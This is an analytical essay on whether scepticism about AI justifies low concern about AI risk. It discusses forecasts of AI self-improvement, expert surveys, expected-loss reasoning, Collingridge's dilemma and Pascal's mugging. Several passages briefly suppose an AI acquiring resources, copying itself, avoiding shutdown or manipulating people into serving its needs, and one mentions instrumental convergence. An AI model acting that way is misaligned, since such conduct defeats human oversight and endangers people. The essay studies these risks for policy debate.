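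METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. But in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz thinks the findings imply that AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year if the trend continues. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration will last only as long as the spending keeps growing.

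Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Anthropic supplied the scores and removed most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative, saying it could help competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even Cotra, who finds the prospect alarming, asked for far more concrete evidence.

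In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such impressions. But even if the figure is accurate, overall progress might be only about twice as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and cannot speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of the time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. Further acceleration would depend on AI taking over more of the remaining work.

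### Where the formula breaks down

The delay formula assumes that the doubling time, D, stays the same. If the first doubling takes four months and AI research makes each later one 10 per cent quicker than the one before, a hundredfold discount delays the 2,000-hour milestone by about 9 months instead of 27.

If growth levels off, the discount can matter far more than the formula implies. Suppose the measured horizon will stop at 5,000 hours with present methods. AI will pass 2,000 hours on the way if the tests are accurate. But if they exaggerate tenfold, the real limit is 500 hours, and AI will never reach 2,000 without a different method, whereas under steady growth the same discount added only 13 months. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, but it points out that the early part of a curve that will flatten looks just like exponential growth. Small differences in the data lead to very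 different estimates of where the curve will level off.

The formula also fails if the discount grows as tasks get longer, which could easily happen because longer projects have more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose the real horizon only triples each time the measured one rises tenfold. It then doubles about 0.48 times for every doubling of the measured horizon, so a doubling time of 4 months on the tests becomes more than 8 months at real work. A sceptic about AI's current ability would then have reason to doubt its rate of progress too. Naam believes the discount is growing in this way. OpenAI's success rates on long tasks give his view little support, while the rough 80 per cent horizons fit it well. Seven months of figures from one company are too few to tell whether the gap will keep widening.

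## Which kinds of scepticism would justify low concern?

People who call AI overrated may mean several things. They may think that companies oversell their products, that the method behind those products is a dead end, or that nobody can build advanced AI. Others think that even advanced AI would change the world slowly, or that talk of future danger mainly helps the companies. Each could be true without the others, and each has different consequences for how worried to be.

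| Claim | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|
| Companies oversell current AI | Forecasts should start from a lower level of ability |
| The present method will not reach advanced AI | Advanced AI will come later, from a method nobody has built yet |
| Nobody can build advanced AI | The dangers of advanced AI will not arise |
| Capable AI gains power only slowly | Society has time to adapt, if it uses that time |
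| Talk of future danger distracts from present harm | Some attention and money should go elsewhere |

### Oversold products

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make perhaps the harshest case against current products in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", which describes language models as programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Quillette rejects the phrase but accepts the related criticism that models do worse the further a task is from their training data.

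If companies exaggerate their systems' abilities tenfold, steady progress would still produce advanced AI only a few doublings later. The delay could be longer if disappointed customers stopped buying and investors stopped paying for larger models. The British government cut its funding for AI research after a critical report in 1973, and in the late 1980s companies abandoned many of their programs built from hand-written rules. Research recovered both times. There is no sign of a third slump so far, as AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected.

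Unreliability can also make a product dangerous. Marcus argues that the harm a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which is often a matter of what it can access. Someone of modest intelligence who held the nuclear codes could destroy the world. When he wrote this in 2023, the company Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any software, although the models still made things up.

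Some people who dismiss the danger of superintelligence share this worry. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. But they warn that AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions by accident, and that a flawed system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. A low opinion of current AI is therefore a reason to worry more about giving it control of anything important.

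### A method that will not get there

Someone may find language models useful and still think that advanced AI needs a different paradigm, or general method of building AI systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

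The critics disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks text alone will never be enough and wants machines to learn by dealing with the world directly. Marcus thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with older methods that reason with explicit symbols. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want systems to learn from the results of their own actions. Mitchell thinks AI lacks a body and emotions.

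The 76 per cent may include people who expect modest additions to current methods to be enough. Field (2025) asked a broader question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 27 per cent of the AI experts who answered agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. Doubts about these paradigms are therefore common among experts.

If they are right, forecasters are waiting for a discovery, and the faults of current models give little indication of when it will come. Brookings nevertheless concluded in July 2025 that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe, partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research at even an ordinary technician's level. OpenAI's later figures for its research agents undercut that reason, though they don't show that language models will reach general intelligence.

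Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts that language models will reach AGI, but he is very worried about the kind of AI he thinks will. In his two essays titled *Foom & Doom* (2025), he expects a later paradigm that learns more like the brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so he thinks this method might need only modest computing power. Once somebody found it, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research. He also expects such systems to be harder to control, because they would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, whereas language models pick up much of their behaviour by imitating human writing.

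Byrnes's scenario assumes that there is a fairly simple method that nobody has found yet. The brain does not prove that one exists, since evolution may have built in much that an engineer would have to supply by hand. Large jumps are also rare in the history of technology. But his scenario is compatible with everything LeCun and Marcus say about language models, so their criticisms do not by themselves support low concern.

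LeCun's low concern depends on other claims. He expects human-level AI to develop gradually, thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and would build limits into the goals that machines pursue. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue a goal with no common sense, because she thinks human intelligence is inseparable from the emotions and culture that shape people's goals. In 2023 they both argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI was not an existential threat. If they are right about how advanced AI would behave, there is less to fear from it even if it develops directly from language models. The need for a new paradigm would only delay the danger if they are wrong.

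### Proofs that nobody can build it

A sound proof that nobody can build advanced AI would justify low concern about it, though not about the misuse of weaker systems, because there would be no advanced AI to prepare for.

Jobst Landgrebe, who works in AI, and the philosopher Barry Smith attempt such a proof in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, made up of the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings.
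2. Such a system keeps changing its own structure, so nobody can describe it with equations that predict its behaviour well.
3. A computer can run only what mathematics can describe.
4. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Even if the first three statements are true, they show only that nobody can make an accurate mathematical copy of a human mind. To reach their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that a machine has to copy the mind to match what it does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of how he thought. They can answer that chess, unlike conversation, has fixed rules. In an earlier paper, they argued that computers could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

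In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran such a test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular personality. A longer conversation might have exposed it, but it handled open-ended conversation well enough to fool most of the judges, even though its developers had no equations for the human mind.

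In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, but argue that producing it by machine learning would take an impossible amount of computation.

They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, below a set length, that responds as a person might at least slightly more often than random guessing would. They prove that any fast method guaranteed to find such a program would also give a fast method for NP-hard problems, a large family that most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve.

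The computation needed for problems like these can grow exponentially. If the number of steps doubled with each yes-or-no detail of the situation, 100 details would require 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern of situations and responses, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn than the hardest one. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies routinely find very good routes.

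Guerzhoy says that anyone repairing the proof must define "human-like" precisely and take account of which kinds of pattern a given learning system picks up most easily. Current models predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that at least this part of human behaviour is not among the hardest patterns to learn. AI could also be advanced without behaving like a person, so long as it did intellectual work as well as one.

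A sceptic who finds an impossibility proof convincing should still allow for a mistake in it. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that the proof is sound, and that without it she would give advanced AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Her estimate drops to 0.05 × 40, or 2 per cent. That would justify much lower concern, but neither argument deserves nearly that much confidence, because each depends on an assumption that its supporters have not established.

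### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a reason for moderate concern that does not require AI to stay weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the notice for a talk by Narayanan at Harvard, outlines the distinction on which the argument depends. It separates three things that can move at different speeds:

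- **Methods:** researchers make the underlying models more capable, sometimes very quickly.
- **Applications:** companies turn the models into products, and have to find out where they fail.
- **Adoption:** people and organisations change how they work so that they can use the products.

Adoption is usually the slowest. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Where mistakes can kill, managers and regulators have good reason to wait for evidence. Many American hospitals adopted a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of the cases when researchers tested it independently in one hospital system.

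Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A model that can plan a company's strategy has no power over the company unless somebody grants it, and they expect people to keep control of important decisions. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track".

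Richards and colleagues add a physical reason for expecting AI to gain power slowly. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build power stations and lay cables. A superintelligent system that killed everyone would lose its supplies unless machines could already do all this work, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. Each step towards a fully automated economy would also give people a chance to intervene. They concede that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building what it needed, and to prevent this they propose working on the manipulation that AI makes possible today.

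Even if all this is right, governments still have work to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to improve resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, criminals use phishing messages to trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it is for a fraud or an ordinary sales campaign, so making a model refuse dangerous requests has limited value. Better email filters and account security protect people whichever model the criminals use.

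The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience over stronger measures, such as restrictions on which models companies may release. Downes, who disagrees with the paper, summarises its three objections to such measures: they punish anticipated harms rather than demonstrated ones, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The paper also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If that reluctance continues, society will not be using the time that slow adoption gives it, and Narayanan's "on track" claim will be hard to defend.

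Their argument also does not justify tolerating present harms. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two authors, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes it a normal technology. Its author thinks some of the policies they propose may still be right, because better defences matter even more if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

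Some dangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, do not depend on wide adoption. The companies that build AI can use a new model at once, and criminals do not wait for regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay is partly a response to somebody who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but expects AI to become dangerous quickly in areas such as computer security and biology.

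Slow adoption is a reason to worry less about a sudden takeover of the economy and about harms that grow only as AI spreads. It is much less reassuring about what a few people could do with a very capable model, or what the model could do inside the company that built it.

### Distraction and motives

Richards and colleagues also argue that concern about extinction by AI may do harm. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would take attention and money from problems AI is causing now, including surveillance, disinformation and its effects on workers. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could destroy civilisation but is so improbable that preventing one gets relatively little funding.

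Policies against the two kinds of danger can also conflict. Limits on publishing models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI and for small companies to compete with large ones. Even Richards and colleagues do not recommend ignoring existential risk, since they would still fund some research into it.

This is an argument about priorities, so it can't justify low concern without a separate reason to think that the future danger is small or distant. A town that spends its whole budget on repairing roads is no less likely to flood. Richards and colleagues do give such reasons, including AI's dependence on human labour, and the case for low concern depends on them.

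Addressing one danger doesn't always mean neglecting another, as the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks that regulators have to deal with both present and future risks and will do so more efficiently if they consider them together. Marcus points out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis.

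Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In 2023 an editorial in Nature claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price replies that the scientists worried about AI include leading figures such as Stuart Russell, and that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss their concerns so confidently.

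AI companies' motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show that a warning is false. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Companies can also have a motive to reassure people. Clegg was an executive at Meta when he urged people to concentrate on AI's existing problems, and LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist when he dismissed the fear of extinction.

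In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read five about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI might do.

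Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

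This is good evidence against one version of the distraction claim. But Richards and colleagues were also worried about laws, research and funding. A participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a minister who spends more on one may have to spend less on the other. Testing that concern would require comparing what governments and funders did before and after they took up existential risk.

### What separates concerned and unconcerned experts

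If low opinions of AI explained low concern, sceptics would expect advanced AI to come much later than worried experts do, or not at all. In April and May 2023, researchers led by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that all the worried participants were specialists in the subject and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

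Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and made forecasts. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and powerful AI as a system that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant intellectual fields.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
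| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups agreed almost exactly that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics' low estimates therefore resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's view more than the view that AI is useless. Some sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was high.

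The researchers looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which dominate public argument about whether AI is overrated, made little difference to the gap.

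Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record a similar objection, that a catastrophe requires a chain of conditions and would not happen if any one of them failed. If five independent conditions each have a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of all five is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The risk is higher if the conditions tend to occur together or if there are other routes to disaster. The concerned group started instead from a comparison with the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents.

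The study involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common these views are. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned group. The researchers later published their analysis in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Field surveyed more people and found a stronger connection with doubts about AI's progress. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

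| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Safety researchers were the most worried and the most inclined to think that present methods could reach AGI. But all their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the survey also came from a single fellowship programme.

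Among all respondents, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. These people may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, or they may have wanted specialists to watch a danger they did not personally worry about.

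Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among survey respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, which would produce the same correlation.

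Two persuasion experiments count against Field's explanation. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, and none of them clearly changed opinions. The texts might have been too short, but the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on the project and learned to summarise the other side's arguments well. Their median estimate of the danger rose by 0.02 percentage points.

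## How much concern does an uncertain danger warrant?

By the end of Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 800. People routinely take precautions against less likely disasters. Whether a precaution is worth taking also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the precaution would reduce the danger and what it costs.

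### Expected loss

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a town has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $500 million of damage. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. A barrier that lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent reduces the expected loss by $4 million a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than that, even though most years would pass without a flood anyway. A barrier that lowers the chance only to 0.9 per cent is worth at most $500,000 a year.

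A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss multiplied by how much the measure reduces the probability of that loss. Preparing for an unlikely danger can therefore be worthwhile, though even a likely danger does not justify every measure.

If risks are judged by expected loss, a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $5 million. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. So expected loss may understate the value of protection against a disaster from which nobody could recover.

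### A safeguard that takes ten years

Stuart Russell argues that the right time to start preparing for a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long the preparation will take. In a comparison from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists made a similar comparison in a 2014 newspaper article.

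The aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when. Nobody knows this about advanced AI, so forecasters must use probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safeguard takes ten years to build and gives no protection until it is finished. Suppose also that advanced AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year if it has not already arrived. If work starts now, the chance that advanced AI arrives before the safeguard is ready is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent. Waiting ten years to start raises the chance to 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 per cent.

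| Yearly chance of arrival | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in ten years | Benefit of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 10 points |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 19 points |
| 1.5% | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 3 points |

The last column gives the difference in percentage points, calculated before rounding. If a sceptic halves the yearly chance of arrival from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the benefit of starting now falls from about 19 points to 12. If the sceptic puts the chance at a tenth of the original 3 per cent, the benefit is still 3 points, which might justify a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one. People who expect advanced AI very soon should prefer quicker measures to a ten-year project, which would probably finish too late.

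Finishing the safeguard too late would not necessarily lead to disaster. If advanced AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard, and no chance with it, starting now would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point at the 3 per cent rate and 0.6 percentage points at the lower rate.

Sceptics could once answer such calculations by saying that the yearly chance was close to zero. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, described how the debate has changed in a post on her site, *Rising Tide* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought that AI of roughly human ability might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and argued that preparations should begin at once because they could take just as long. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparation a waste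 of time. By 2025, many people with long timelines were predicting 10 or 20 years, the same forecast that people with short timelines had used to argue for starting immediately.

Not everyone's forecast has moved as much. A commenter on the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* thought the change was confined to technology circles, and said that a room full of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. The median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is also still 2050. Even on that timeline, a safeguard that takes decades to develop could arrive too late.

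### What waiting can teach

The lead-time example assumes that a safeguard will work equally well whenever people start it. The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in his 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*. Russell had asked whether it would be too soon to worry about a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Hanson replied that the warning about AI is much vaguer, more like hearing about nuclear weapons in 1500. He thinks the best response to such a warning is usually to build up general resources and wait until more is known.

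Hanson also points out that Russell wants much more than a few extra researchers. Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective; a satellite navigator, for example, minimises travel time. Russell wants the whole field to replace them with machines that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Such a large change needs a stronger case than a small research programme does.

We can add Hanson's doubt about the usefulness of early research to the example. Suppose a safeguard started in ten years would certainly suit the systems people build, but one started now has only a 60 per cent chance of suiting them. With a 3 per cent yearly chance of arrival, starting now gives a 0.74 × 0.60 = 44 per cent chance of having a working safeguard in time, while waiting gives 54 per cent. Starting now is better only if the early work has more than a 74 per cent chance of suiting the systems. If the yearly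 chance of arrival is 1.5 per cent, that threshold rises to 86 per cent. So someone who doubts both that AI will arrive soon and that early research will be useful has a much better case for waiting than someone who doubts only one of them.

Researchers can start now and change course later. Waiting teaches people little unless somebody studies the problem in the meantime. Nobody in 1500 could experiment on a nucleus, but researchers today can test safeguards on working AI models. What they learn may not apply to a different paradigm, so that part of Hanson's objection still stands.

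Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. It is a reason to delay irreversible measures, such as a dam that floods a valley, but also to act early against irreversible harm, because such harm takes away a society's later choices.

The information that people are waiting for may also come too late to use. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord expects uncertainty about AI's arrival to last almost until it happens, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He compares politicians who put off preparing for AI to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, notes that experts also consider no eruption a credible outcome, and carries on as if the volcano were certain not to erupt.

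Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. He uses this uncertainty to argue against abandoning slow projects. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of such AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this problem affects new technologies in general. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

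Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that cars would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies depended on the car. The UCLA Law Review's *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology going will obstruct attempts to control it.

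AI sceptics can use the dilemma to argue that it is too early to know what to regulate, while their opponents can use it to argue that it will soon be too late. Collingridge's solution was to make decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo easily. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, for example by using many small units instead of a few very large ones.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money. To decide how much to spend, people need some idea of how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had denied they could predict. Croy concludes that some, but not necessarily all, of the designs developers pursue should be easy to correct. His objection means that even a cautious policy depends on rough forecasts. Collingridge's solution also cannot help with a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

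### When precautions do harm

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people should not go ahead with an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this principle would forbid every course of action, including the precautions themselves. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects patients from unknown side effects, but some people it would have cured may die in the meantime. According to Sunstein, the principle seems clear only when people ignore some of the dangers.

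A ban on AI research has the same problem. Russell himself wrote, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that ending the research would mean giving up "a golden opportunity to improve the human condition". He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban.

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year by speeding up medical research, and that a ban would delay it by ten years. The delay would lead to ten million deaths, or one in 800 of the world's eight billion people. If we count only people alive now, the ban would save more lives in expectation than it loses only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. The median sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the entire risk slightly below that, while the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent.

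Less drastic rules can also have unwanted effects. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a compulsory $5 million safety test, but the expense could keep a ten-person firm out of the market. The rule would then protect the largest developers from competition.

In the same book, Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought people could reasonably guard against the worst case in those situations, provided they also considered the cost of the precautions and the new dangers they would create.

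### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule can give absurd advice when a probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a well-known version. In a simple form, an unarmed stranger asks a woman for the $100 in her purse and promises to return tomorrow with a thousand trillion dollars. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, so the expected value of his promise is $1,000. That is ten times what he wants from her, and the rule tells her to hand over the money. If she decides the chance is smaller, he can promise more.

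Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. On this reasoning, if extinction is almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future human lives, preventing it should always come first, however improbable it is.

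The Pascal's mugging objection has little force against probabilities like 1 in 800. Airliners carry life jackets, though the chance that any given flight will end in the sea is far smaller. But the case for a measure depends on how much it reduces the risk. A project that removes a thousandth of a 1 in 800 risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in a million, and its supporters may have no evidence of even that effect. If they justify its cost mainly by the number of people who might live in the future, their argument is much closer to Pascal's mugging.

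### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI well enough for governments to rely on it. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory and have to rely on personal judgement.

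Estimates of the danger vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph. People also interpret such estimates differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15 per cent.

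Forecasters' past accuracy cannot show which of them to trust about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

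They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these figures, because a state should not limit people's freedom for reasons those people could reasonably reject. They want policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that calling a risk negligible is also a forecast, but a less precise one. She worked for Metaculus, the forecasting website, and thinks numbers can be useful even when there are few similar cases to learn from. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters could follow troop movements, and Russia had invaded its neighbours before,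 so their success is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but as one reader of their essay pointed out, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. Their criticism of the figures is convincing, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small. Their case against restrictions therefore depends on the principle that anyone who wants to limit freedom has to justify it. People who think developers are imposing a risk on everybody else will want the developers to justify that risk instead.

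### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises people who argue that nobody knows what will happen and so everything will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he asks readers to imagine that astronomers have seen an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not make it safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1 per cent chance would not show that extinction was unlikely, because the possibilities are not equally likely and anyone could make extinction look less likely by adding more of them.

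Base rates don't settle the question either. Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent ape-descended species wiped out the one before it, and these suggest a risk near 100 per cent. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about what AI is like.

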